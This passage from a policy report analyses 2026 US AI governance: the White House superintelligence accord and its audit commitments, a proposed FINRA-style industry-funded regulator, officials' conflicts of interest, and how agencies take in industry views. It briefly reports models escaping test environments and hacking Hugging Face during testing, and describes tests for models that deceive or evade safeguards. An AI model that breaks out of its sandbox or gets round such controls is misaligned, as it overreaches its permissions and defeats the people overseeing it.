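Export controls thus served as a kind of backstop, much harsher than a 30-day review. But a backstop makes firms more willing to accept a rule only if refusing the rule makes the backstop more likely to be used. Anthropic had favoured the review and still lost its best models for 19 days, and the other intervention fell on OpenAI, which had also supported the order. Officials probably acted against these two because their models looked the most dangerous, but companies that had resisted the review still had no reason to think that supporting it would have protected them.

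The largest companies got the details of the voluntary scheme first. On 4 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House to clear up confusion over the rules (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The administration did not publish the rulebook, which left smaller labs unhappy. In early November it was still refusing to release information on the framework (The Information, "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework"). Without the text, outsiders cannot compare it with what the large companies asked for, as they could with California's bills.

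### The industry-funded regulator that stalled in August

Demis Hassabis of Google had been pitching officials on his plan for a self-regulator funded by the AI industry. Many executives supported the idea, according to the Journal's report in the Hindustan Times. Zuckerberg, Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. They worried about who would be chosen to run the body and thought it might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each told Trump so in a separate conversation.

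*Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that dates Zuckerberg's call to the week of 17 August. On 4 September officials were still weighing Hassabis's model against voluntary ratings like Hollywood's. Later that month the Journal reported that Trump had not agreed to set up the industry-funded body, frustrating some of his staff.

Constantin sees a pattern of binding reviews becoming voluntary after contact with industry. That overstates the May case, because the draft that Sacks persuaded Trump to drop was already voluntary. But the government's planned role did shrink. The May draft gave officials up to 90 days with a model, the June order gave them 30, and the August debate was about which kind of industry body should do the reviews.

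The opponents' worry about concentrated power is worth taking seriously, because a standards body dominated by three companies could write rules to suit those companies' models, which is the entry-barrier capture that Carpenter and Moss describe. But the objection applies to the design of the body, and an independent board or open membership might have answered it. According to the same report, the three executives also told Trump that they preferred the administration's existing light touch, which a better-designed regulator would not have given them.

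### The accord of 29 September

By mid-September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and others were calling for a coordinated slowdown in AI development. Trump replied that the only regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president". On 29 September, he and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term he now prefers to "artificial intelligence".

Zuckerberg appears to have been the accord's main author. He discussed the idea with the House speaker, Mike Johnson, when they sat together at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then talked to Huang about principles that the companies could agree on. *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (NDTV, 2026) summarises this account, which first appeared in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). Gold had one source and two others who confirmed the story (Stan,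 2026, *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Five people then told Politico much the same, and two of them added that Huang and administration officials had helped to shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico, but on the day of the signing Zuckerberg himself told reporters that the leaders had drafted a list of principles (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The industry's authorship is therefore the best-established fact about its influence in Washington that year.

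Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI signed the accord. The heads of Microsoft and AMD, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and two Palantir executives attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), from a partisan outlet, quotes the text at length. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models undertakes to do four things:

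1. Run internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop it hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. Empower an internal team to check that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
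4. Designate an independent committee of the board of directors to receive the teams' and auditors' reports and see that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The text says that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The clause on hacking responds to real cases, disclosed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, in which models got out of their test environments (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The leaders of six rival companies also accepted outside audits, which was a change at least for Meta, whose earlier policy essay had not mentioned them. But the Associated Press reported that the companies were already taking some of the measures or had already promised to.

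The words "as intended" weaken the audit, because the company decides what its controls should achieve and the auditor checks only whether they achieve it. Illinois's law has the same gap, but a developer there must at least publish the framework its auditors will use. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that the accord does not settle who picks the auditors or what standards they apply. An independent board committee is also a weaker check where one person controls the company. Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so its directors depend on him for their seats. The purpose of the May draft was to let officials see models before release, but none of the four commitments does this.

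The accord sets no penalty for companies that break it. Trump called it "morally binding" and argued that the companies would police each other because "their companies are at stake". Rivals have some reason to report each other, but they share an interest in keeping standards low, and each is likely to need the others' leniency after its own next accident. Existing law might help a little. A company that falsely told the public it had passed an audit could face a claim for deception, but one that stopped hiring auditors and admitted it probably could not.

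### What has happened under it

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office (KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026)). The task force has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which puts the deadline in mid-February 2027.

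The task force's first decision was to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability" (Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Sacks, whose call stopped the May order, co-chairs that council, so he has a leading part in advising the officials who will decide whether to propose anything firmer.

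On 3 December the task force met the six companies and they agreed dates, which the accord had lacked. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Commitment | Date |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house group to watch over safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say how and when technical controls will be introduced | 31 December 2026 |
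| Adopt the company's own minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene the board committee | 31 January 2027 |

These dates make the accord easier to check, because reporters can ask each company in January whom it has hired. Officials got this without any new law. But the pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline and will start work a month before the companies must have any standards to audit against. The commitment on the board committee is only an aim. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the committee would "review its compliance with the Accord", so part of each company will judge whether that company has kept its word.

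### Who had a stake

Sacks served as AI adviser as a special government employee, a status for part-time or temporary government staff. Because of that status, the Office of Government Ethics required his venture firm to sell only some of its AI holdings. The firm's portfolio, worth billions of dollars, still includes stakes in many AI start-ups and in SpaceX, which owns the frontier developer xAI. Sacks had also invested in Meta. Some officials privately looked into whether he could profit by blocking regulation, but the Journal's report in the Hindustan Times gives no outcome.

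Although Sacks had left the adviser's job by May and arguably called Trump as a private citizen, he was co-chairing the science council, and someone in that position owes the president disinterested advice. These investments gave him a conflict of interest under the National Academies' definition, but it is unclear which way they pushed him. A delay before release would hurt xAI somewhat if it took part. The effect on start-ups is harder to predict, since some compete with the largest developers and others build products on those developers' models. Sacks had also argued for limited government involvement throughout his time as adviser, which fits sincere conviction as well as self-interest.

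Trump has a stake too. Hindustan Times' *How Donald Trump and Jensen Huang forged their powerful alliance*, another reprint from the Journal, reported that his personal accounts had bought millions of dollars of Nvidia shares since he returned to office. A White House spokesperson said independent managers handle his portfolio and he does not pick stocks. That answers the charge that he trades on what he knows, but he still has a conflict of interest if he knows which shares he owns.

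Companies and their leaders have also given to Trump's causes. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million, and Nvidia committed $25 million to the new White House ballroom. Meta agreed to pay $22 million to Trump's presidential library, but that was part of the settlement of a lawsuit over his suspension from its platforms (Hindustan Times' *She Brought Meta and Trump Together*). Money alone does not seem to decide policy, or the May order, which Brockman's company supported, would have done better. Donations may secure a hearing more reliably than a favorable decision.

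Lobbying disclosures are of limited use in tracing any of this. Companies must report what they spend on federal lobbying, but the law's definition of a lobbyist mainly covers people who spend at least a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying. A chief executive who occasionally calls the president falls outside that definition, and an investor with friends in the White House most likely does too.

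### What the companies want from Congress

Trump's officials complained to executives that the industry's divisions made consensus hard to reach. The divisions are real. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the main policy statements of five companies in November.

| Company | Review before release | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency should test models and be able to block a release | Assessors must be independent, with random assignment as one method |
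| OpenAI | CAISI should become the government's main testing body; nothing on whether it could halt a release | Every state law should require them |
| Google | Developers would certify their own models to an industry-funded, government-supervised body | Yearly, at first checking mainly whether a company followed its own process |
| Microsoft (2023 proposal) | A new regulator should license models | Outside testing as part of the licence |
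| Meta | Opposes it; would lend the government partly trained models and staff during training | Not mentioned |

In its statement, Meta argued directly against the 30 days in the June order, warning that a delay of "even" a month could make the United States lose its lead. Anthropic's position is the furthest from Meta's. Its proposal would subject Anthropic itself to a government veto, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all developers want to write their own rules. It would also have companies report stolen model weights within 15 days and protect whistleblowers across the industry.

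Two members of Trump's circle suspect that AI companies ask for regulation to serve their own interests. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic, in a post on X, of a regulatory capture strategy built on fear-mongering. In September 2026 Vice President JD Vance told reporters that companies "begging the government to regulate them" looked to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse". The suspicion is reasonable in principle, because strict rules can protect incumbents, but it explains little of what happened in 2026. The companies that asked for binding rules did not get them, and the people who wanted light regulation got most of what they asked for. Sacks thinks product liability and anti-fraud law are largely enough for now, and Meta's leaders would have little reason to disagree.

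The companies also disagree about state laws. Anthropic opposes any federal law that would override state laws unless it meets or exceeds the standards in Anthropic's own proposal. OpenAI would let the states build towards a national standard and leave national security and highly technical reviews to the federal government. Google appears to defer to federal authority on national security without taking an explicit position on the rest.

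Late in 2025, Huang told Trump, Sacks and Wiles in the Oval Office that Trump needed to prevent a burdensome patchwork of state laws, according to the Journal's profile in the Hindustan Times. Shortly afterwards, Trump signed an executive order attacking states that regulate AI. New York still finished its law in March 2026, and Illinois passed a stricter one in July. Only Congress or the courts can displace a state statute, and KUNR noted that Congress had passed no broad AI law as of October.

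Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections and take control in January 2027. According to Transformer's "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy", this makes strong AI legislation much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. If he vetoed a bill, overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house. An AI executive who can persuade the president to reject a bill will therefore still have considerable power, even when the industry's opponents lead Congress.

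### Whose veto was it?

The cancelled ceremony in May is the best evidence of a de facto veto in Washington. With most dropped rules, nobody can say what officials would have done without the pressure. This time the White House had chosen the day and sent the invitations, so it is fairly clear that Trump would have signed if nobody had objected. The effect on the policy was small, though, because he signed a similar order 12 days later. The shorter review period may have come from the callers, from the other industry officials who wanted 14 days, or from concern about allied testing.

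The opponents seem to have achieved more in August, but the evidence of their influence is weaker. Trump had not committed to the industry-funded regulator, and his aides had mostly failed to persuade him that AI had serious downsides. He might have rejected the plan even if he had not heard from Zuckerberg, Musk or Huang.

In both episodes the power to block belonged to the president, and a few men could sometimes get him to use it. Neither was a veto by the industry, since OpenAI and Anthropic lost in May, and many executives, along with Hassabis, lost in August. A single objection could sink a proposal, but only if it came from someone Trump would listen to, and he remained free to ignore even those people. He signed the June order after Sacks had talked him out of the first one, and his Commerce Department took Anthropic's models off the market. This kind of influence is less secure than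 a formal veto because it lasts only as long as the relationship. Huang lost his job at Nvidia in November and presumably lost much of his usefulness to the rest of the industry with it.

Anonymous reporting supports this account only up to a point. Several outlets agree that the calls took place, but they may have talked to the same people. The claim that Sacks changed Trump's mind reached the Journal second-hand, from people Wiles had told. Officials who had lost an argument also had a motive to blame an outsider with investments and spare the president. The evidence on the record is thinner. It consists of Trump's remark about a "blocker", the texts of the two orders, the accord and Zuckerberg's comments on how it came about. This evidence shows that the rules became looser and that companies wrote the last of them, but not what anyone said to Trump on the phone.

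Congress may learn more about Huang's calls with Trump about AI rules. Democrats investigating Huang have asked the White House to preserve all communications between the two men, and from January their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas. But the requests concern chip exports and a suspected Chinese intelligence contact, so the calls about AI rules may be revealed only if someone on those committees asks about them.

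## The plan for an industry-funded AI regulator modelled on FINRA

The proposed AI self-regulator that stalled in August 2026 would have given AI companies more influence over the rules than consultation does but, at least on paper, not a veto. It was modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body that writes and enforces rules for the American firms that sell shares and bonds to the public. Brokers have funded FINRA and its predecessor since the late 1930s, so the idea has a long record to judge it by.

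### What Hassabis proposed

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, asked the United States to set up a standards body for the most capable models. Industry would provide most of the money, enough to hire leading researchers and pay for the computing needed for large-scale tests. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold would count as "frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were public. Models below the threshold, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

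Developers would hand over a frontier model for review up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other high-risk abilities, and check for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Taking part would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", Hassabis wrote, the government could make passing them a condition of release in the US market.

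The board's independence is less clear than much of the coverage suggested. Hassabis asked for a board that "includes" independent technical experts and open-source representatives, which a few seats would satisfy. The claim that most members would be independent comes from Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), which is based on an interview with him. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), the company's version from a month earlier, combines independent directors with industry representatives but does not give proportions.

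The move from voluntary to compulsory review is the weakest part of the plan. Hassabis did not say who would decide when the tests were good enough to become compulsory. If the body decided, the companies that funded it, sat on its board and helped write its tests would have a large influence on when those tests began to bind them. A company that preferred voluntary review could delay the change without openly opposing it, by continuing to point out faults in the tests, some of which would be real. Yoshua Bengio, quoted in Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026), accepted the practical case for a voluntary start but wanted a precise timetable for ending it.

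The review would also happen only before release. The models that hacked Hugging Face that summer did so during testing, so a check before release could have come too late.

### The Treasury's version

Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Bessent had helped develop. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of that report, the new body would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises the securities markets and FINRA. Banks worried about cyberattacks and technology companies tired of improvised orders would help set its standards. The unnamed sources did not specify who would pay, what the tests would involve or what the SEC would do. A draft executive order later circulated within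 the administration before the plan stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

The SEC is an odd choice to supervise AI. Kahn explains the choice by saying that no other federal agency has explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulators and oversee them, but Congress has set up similar arrangements under other agencies for the power grid and horse racing. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) notes that the SEC has the most experience with self-regulators but lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model could help make a biological weapon. He would build the supervisor out of CAISI, the federal testing centre, and keep it in the Commerce Department.

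### How FINRA makes a rule

FINRA oversees about 3,500 firms and roughly 620,000 brokers, according to Financial Advisor's *Critics Slam Finra's Industry Tilt At House Hearing* (2026). Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. Member firms cover FINRA's costs, mainly through fees based on their revenue, staff and trading, so the largest pay the most.

Thomas counts 12 public governors and 10 industry governors on FINRA's board. A public governor may have no material business relationship with a member firm, while an industry governor must have a current or recent one. FINRA (2023) told a House committee that firms elect several of the industry governors to represent different parts of the business. Despite the public majority, an industry governor can lead the board. Its chairman is Scott Curtis, the chief operating officer of the brokerage firm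 Raymond James Financial (FINRA, 2026).

A new rule normally goes through five steps:

1. FINRA's staff draft it, usually with advice from committees on which brokers sit.
2. The board votes on it. For larger changes FINRA also publishes a draft and invites comments.
3. FINRA files the rule with the SEC, which publishes it so that anyone can comment.
4. The SEC approves the rule if it is consistent with federal securities law and rejects it if not. It has 45 days, which it can extend in stages to 240, and if it misses the final deadline the rule counts as approved.
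5. At any later time the SEC can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rule on its own initiative.

Fee changes and some minor rules take effect as soon as FINRA files them, though the SEC can suspend them.

Brokers have the most influence in the first two steps. They can persuade staff to drop an idea before anyone outside hears of it. On the board, the 10 industry governors cannot defeat a proposal alone, but they can if two public governors join them. After the filing, brokers can only send the SEC their objections and then sue, as anyone else can. They cannot escape a rule by resigning from FINRA without leaving the business.

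Member firms have no veto over FINRA's rules, but they do have a formal veto over its by-laws, which settle matters such as the make-up of the board. In 2007 FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, needed its members' approval to merge with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. It offered each firm $35,000, citing the money the merger would save, and about 64 percent of the firms that voted approved.

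### FINRA's record

The sharpest criticism backed by numbers concerns FINRA's handling of high-risk firms. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label such firms "restricted", it labelled none. Kahn reports that SLCG Economic Consulting searched public records of customer complaints, regulatory actions and links to expelled firms, and found at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers, and public records may not contain everything FINRA knew. The 13 brokerages were also only about 0.4 percent of member firms. But the rule was meant to catch the worst few, and it is hard to explain why FINRA labelled none if even half of SLCG's cases were sound.

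Kahn also cites Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, who said fines are so low that some large brokerages would rather pay one occasionally than pay for compliance. Bennett set some of those fines, which makes his claim more credible than the same complaint from an investors' lawyer.

The evidence in FINRA's favour is mostly about how often it inspects. Investment advisers, who sell advice about securities, have no self-regulator, so the SEC must examine the larger ones itself. In January 2011 the SEC's staff reported to Congress, in their *Study on Enhancing Investment Adviser Examinations*, that the average registered adviser could expect an examination less than once every 11 years. FINRA has examined brokerage firms at least once every four years. Advisers and brokerage firms do similar work under the same federal agency, so the comparison is a fairly good test of what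 industry funding can achieve. It covers only how often examiners visited, though, not what they did with their findings. The SEC has since examined advisers more often, while FINRA is moving certain firms from a four-year cycle to a six-year one, according to FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates*.

Brokers also have complaints about FINRA. Morrison Foerster's *FINRA Enforcement Review Recommends Greater Process, Transparency, and Proportionality* describes an outside review that FINRA commissioned and released on 30 June 2026. Paul Eckert, a law professor, and Troy Paredes, a former SEC commissioner, recommended roughly what a firm under investigation would ask for. In its response, FINRA (2026) agreed that a self-regulator should take a "distinct" approach, which relies on industry feedback and tries to deal with risks before they call for discipline. That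 approach may prevent harm sooner than a fine would, but a captured regulator would describe leniency in the same way.

Even strong critics of FINRA have stopped short of calling for its abolition. PIABA is a group of lawyers who represent investors, and its *Only Legislative Action Will Fix FINRA's Systematic Problems* (2026) accuses FINRA of neglecting investor protection for decades but still calls it "worth fixing". The record suggests that industry funding has paid for more supervision than Congress would have funded, and that this supervision is too lenient with some of the firms that most need it.

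### The overseer that auditors paid for

American accountants tried something closer to Hassabis's voluntary stage. In 1977, under pressure from Congress, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants set up a Public Oversight Board to oversee a programme in which audit firms checked one another's work every three years. Most of the board's members were eminent outsiders, and its last chairman, Charles Bowsher, had run the federal government's audit office. The board's money came from dues that audit firms paid to a section of the institute, and no federal law required them to pay.

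In January 2000 an investigation required by the SEC found more than 8,000 breaches of auditor independence rules at PricewaterhouseCoopers, many because staff held shares in companies the firm audited. The SEC asked the oversight board to review the other big firms' compliance. In May the institute's section told the board it would not pay for the reviews. Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, protested publicly, and a new charter in 2001 promised the board a more secure budget.

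The energy company Enron collapsed that December, after years of misleading accounts that Arthur Andersen had audited. Weeks later Andersen announced that it had passed its latest check, which its rival Deloitte had carried out. The next SEC chairman, Harvey Pitt, then proposed a new private overseer after talks with the largest audit firms but without consulting the existing board. The board's members voted that month to disband.

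In July 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The SEC appoints the board's five members, no more than two of whom may be certified accountants, and must approve its rules and budget. The board's own inspectors examine audit firms. Most of its money comes from a compulsory levy on listed companies, based on their market value, so an audit firm that dislikes an inspection cannot withhold that funding.

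The old board's independent members did not protect it, because the firms did not need to outvote them when the institute could refuse to pay a bill. Google's paper lists the accounting board among its examples of industry-funded regulators, but the firms that board regulates have no seats on it and do not provide most of its money. The accounting board is a better precedent for a government-appointed regulator with its own levy than for the body Google describes.

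### Three alternatives

The federal agency that Amodei wants would have no voluntary stage and could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes a later draft bill that looked softer, which Anthropic had privately shared with lawmakers before it leaked. The draft would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports, let companies pay the evaluators who check their models, and set such a high bar for blocking a release that critics doubted the power would ever be used. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of it. A veto that officials can hardly ever use protects the public little more than having no veto, so the wording of that threshold matters as much as the choice of a public agency over a private one.

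Another option is to license private regulators, as Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide what outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum acceptable risk of some harm, and license private regulators that could show they achieved them. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would compete to find better methods. The danger is that a company picks the most lenient one. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy cite the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers of the bonds they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. As a safeguard, Hadfield and Clark would let the government withdraw licences, but it would have to be able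 to tell a lenient regulator from an efficient one.

Dean Ball's version, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, is voluntary for developers. Those certified by a licensed private body would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Developers would therefore lose something by refusing only if such lawsuits are a serious threat. Bessent has opposed trades of this kind. In September 2026 he told a House committee that the government should not give the labs a "blank check on liability", and that letting large labs achieve regulatory capture would stop innovation, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*.

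Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency with a wider remit than Amodei proposes, covering safety tests, transparency, competition and the protection of personal data. They object to the comparison with FINRA because FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, is supervised by the SEC and builds on nearly a century of securities regulation. AI has no comparable statutes or agency, so a self-regulator would mostly enforce its members' own standards, an arrangement similar to the one accountants had before 2002.

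Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a government agency every advantage of a self-regulator, but he doubts that it would. He estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. He adds that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will but would have no such power over a private board. A new agency could also take years to set up, and its wide remit would attract lobbying from many other industries.

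| Model | Who sets the tests | Who can stop a release | Where companies could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's body | The body, with developers' help at first | The body, once review is compulsory | Board seats, funding, delay of the compulsory stage |
| Amodei's agency | The agency and outside evaluators | The agency, from the start | The legal threshold for blocking, the choice of evaluators |
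| Licensed private regulators | Competing private bodies, to meet the government's goals | The private regulator | Choosing a lenient regulator |
| New expert agency | The agency | The agency | Lobbying Congress, the president and the agency |

### Who would control the body

Hassabis's outline could produce a tough regulator or a tame one, depending on choices that he left open.

Thomas recommends that the board have two or three more independent governors than industry ones, and that developers elect their representatives together so that no single company owns a seat. But he would also require any new independent governor to win majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents, because he thinks the industry must respect the people who judge it. With 10 industry governors, five could block any candidate by withholding their votes. Companies would have no veto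 over the rules, but they could veto the people who make them, which over a few years could give them nearly as much power. Nguyen and colleagues warn of a similar problem at FINRA, where critics worry that public governors' own changing interests pull the board away from the public's priorities.

Funding matters at least as much, as the accountants showed. Suppose the body employs 300 engineers at $1 million a year each, and six developers cover the payroll equally through voluntary contributions. Any one of them could withdraw $50 million, a sixth of the payroll, during an awkward investigation. Thomas instead proposes a compulsory charge on the companies that supply computing power, who would pass it on to all their customers, with upper and lower limits set in the statute. If spending on computing were $300 billion a year, a charge of 0.1 percent would raise the same $300 million, and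 no developer could threaten to withhold it.

Nguyen and colleagues would go further. They would let AI companies fund only shared testing equipment, not the work of deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean. Separate institutions with a record of public service would run the evaluations, such as RAND, which has long done classified research, working with the Center for Democracy & Technology. This division is cleaner than any in Hassabis's essay, but they do not say where the neutral money would come from. Congress is the obvious source, but Thomas wants industry to pay because congressional budgets are unreliable.

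Whoever writes the tests needs access to the models. Nguyen and colleagues point out that companies now grant access one release at a time, at their own discretion and under non-disclosure agreements. They would combine access and funding in multi-year agreements, which would also cover models that companies use only internally, so that neither could be quietly withdrawn. Hassabis would have developers help write the first tests, and expects the body to build up its own secret tests later so that nobody can train a model to pass them. That order is reasonable, since the companies know most about their models, but the plan needs a date for the switch. He would also let the body decide which models count as frontier-class. Thomas would give that decision to the government supervisor, because the body's members would want to draw the line where it suited them.

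The last choice is who can overrule the body. Google's paper accepts that a government agency should have the "ultimate veto", but an agency that can only reject rules cannot make the body write them. Thomas thinks that a self-regulator left alone would write one set of rules to satisfy the statute and then stop. He would let the government supervisor demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline and impose its own if the response is inadequate.

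The history of securities regulation suggests that a backstop of this kind grows. According to a Cato Institute commentary, William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, wanted the government to keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hoped never to use it. Exchanges and brokers fell short, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over their rules and discipline. Cato argues that government control over an AI body would grow in the same way and the body would lose the speed that justified it, particularly since courts have begun to insist on government review before a private regulator can expel a firm. It would prefer several small bodies, each under an agency that already knows the field, with CAISI setting a common minimum so that companies could not seek out the most lenient one. But the growth of the SEC's powers can also be read as the system correcting itself, which the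 accountants' board had no means of doing until Congress replaced it.

A strong supervisor also gives companies another body to lobby. If the president can dismiss its head, an executive who cannot win a vote on the board may be able to get the same result with a phone call. Thomas would limit the supervisor to subjects listed in the statute and require it to give reasons and defend them in court. These constraints would also slow down honest officials.

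Some supporters want the arrangement to be temporary. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*, an opinion piece in favour of the plan, would give any compulsory regime five years to show that it had improved security without becoming a cartel for the largest labs. An expiry date would make it easier to get rid of a captured regulator, but also a good one, because companies that disliked it would only have to stop Congress from renewing it.

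## How US agencies take in industry views: open comment and negotiated rules

Government agencies, not bodies like FINRA, write most federal regulation in the United States. They usually hear from industry through open comment, which lawyers call notice and comment. Occasionally an agency uses negotiated rulemaking, in which it invites the affected interests to bargain over the draft. One member of the bargaining committee can usually prevent an agreement, but the agency can then write the rule alone.

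### What open comment requires

*The Administrative Conference and Empirical Research* (Pierce, 2015) sets out the procedure in the Administrative Procedure Act. The agency publishes a notice of the proposed rule, takes comments from any interested member of the public, and issues a final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. It must also answer the comments. Levin (2025) explains that courts had treated this duty as part of judging whether a rule was arbitrary, but in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* the Supreme Court called it a procedural duty under the Act. A court can therefore strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection, but the agency does not have to agree with the objection.

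Pierce argues that the courts' other demands have tilted the process towards regulated firms. The proposal must foreshadow the final rule and disclose the data the agency relies on. An agency that changes its mind after publishing a proposal may have to start again, so it has good reason to settle everything beforehand. The stage before the proposal takes about twice as long as the stage after it, and the Act does not require the agency to disclose whom it meets during the earlier stage. Regulated firms can always challenge a rule that costs them money, while courts often refuse to hear people who would have benefited from a stricter one.

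Companies also have a stronger financial reason to comment than the public does. Pierce imagines an air quality rule that would bring $3 billion in benefits to 300 million people and cost ten firms $1 billion. Each person has only $10 at stake, too little to justify a week spent reading the proposal, while each firm has $100 million at stake and could readily spend $10 million on lawyers and consultants. Officials will hear mostly from the ten firms, even though the rule's benefits are three times its costs.

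### Does business get what it asks for?

Businesses submit more comments than anyone else. The Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that favours stronger regulation, cites a study of 40 rules that four labour and transport agencies issued between 1994 and 2001. Businesses filed 57 percent of the comments, governments 19 percent, and other groups and individuals 22 percent.

A group can submit a large share of the comments without influencing the rule. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, tested for influence on more than 30 rules, using almost 1,700 comments from the same years. They found that only business commenters influenced the content of the final rules, and that this influence grew as business's share of the comments rose. Earlier studies had found no such bias.

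This is some of the best evidence that open comment favours industry, but it could mean either that officials defer to business or that business sends better comments. Proof that a deadline is impossible to meet is a better reason to change a rule than an angry letter is. The evidence also covers only a few agencies in the 1990s, so it may not apply well to an AI regulator.

Officials also refuse many of commenters' requests. *When Will They Listen?*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, a research centre generally sceptical of regulation, looked at rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues that commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, while requests to change the substance succeeded significantly less often. Agencies replied in most detail to comments on a rule's legal foundation but rarely changed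 policy in response to those comments.

Love (2026), in *Hearing, Not Heeding*, found a similar pattern in 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. He separated each rule's binding text from its preamble, where the agency explains its reasoning and discusses the comments, and tracked changes in the binding text. About two-thirds of the citations to comments came with no responsive change. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that officials cite comments to build a record that will stand up in court, while keeping the policy they wanted.

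Counting how often an agency mentions Google or Meta will therefore overstate their influence. But Love's result is consistent with the finding about business, because business can win most of the requests that officials grant even if officials reject most requests. The result also doesn't rule out earlier influence, since a firm that got its way before the proposal would have nothing to ask for in its comment.

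Interest groups' influence on a rule also depends on which other parts of government are paying attention to it. Yackee (2006), in *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, analysed 40 rules and 1,444 interest group comments and found that attention from Congress limited the groups' influence, but attention from the president did not. This fits Weingast's view that producers do best when politicians have no reason to care.

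Groups get a second chance to lobby at the White House, where the Office of Management and Budget reviews important rules before agencies issue them. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 of these reviewed rules. A rule was more likely to change when only business groups lobbied the office, but not when only public interest groups did.

### The meetings before the proposal

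The best record of who talks to officials early in rulemaking comes from banking. After the financial crisis, Congress passed the Volcker Rule, which stops banks from making certain speculative investments with their own money, and left the key definitions to regulators. Five federal bodies then voluntarily published logs of their meetings.

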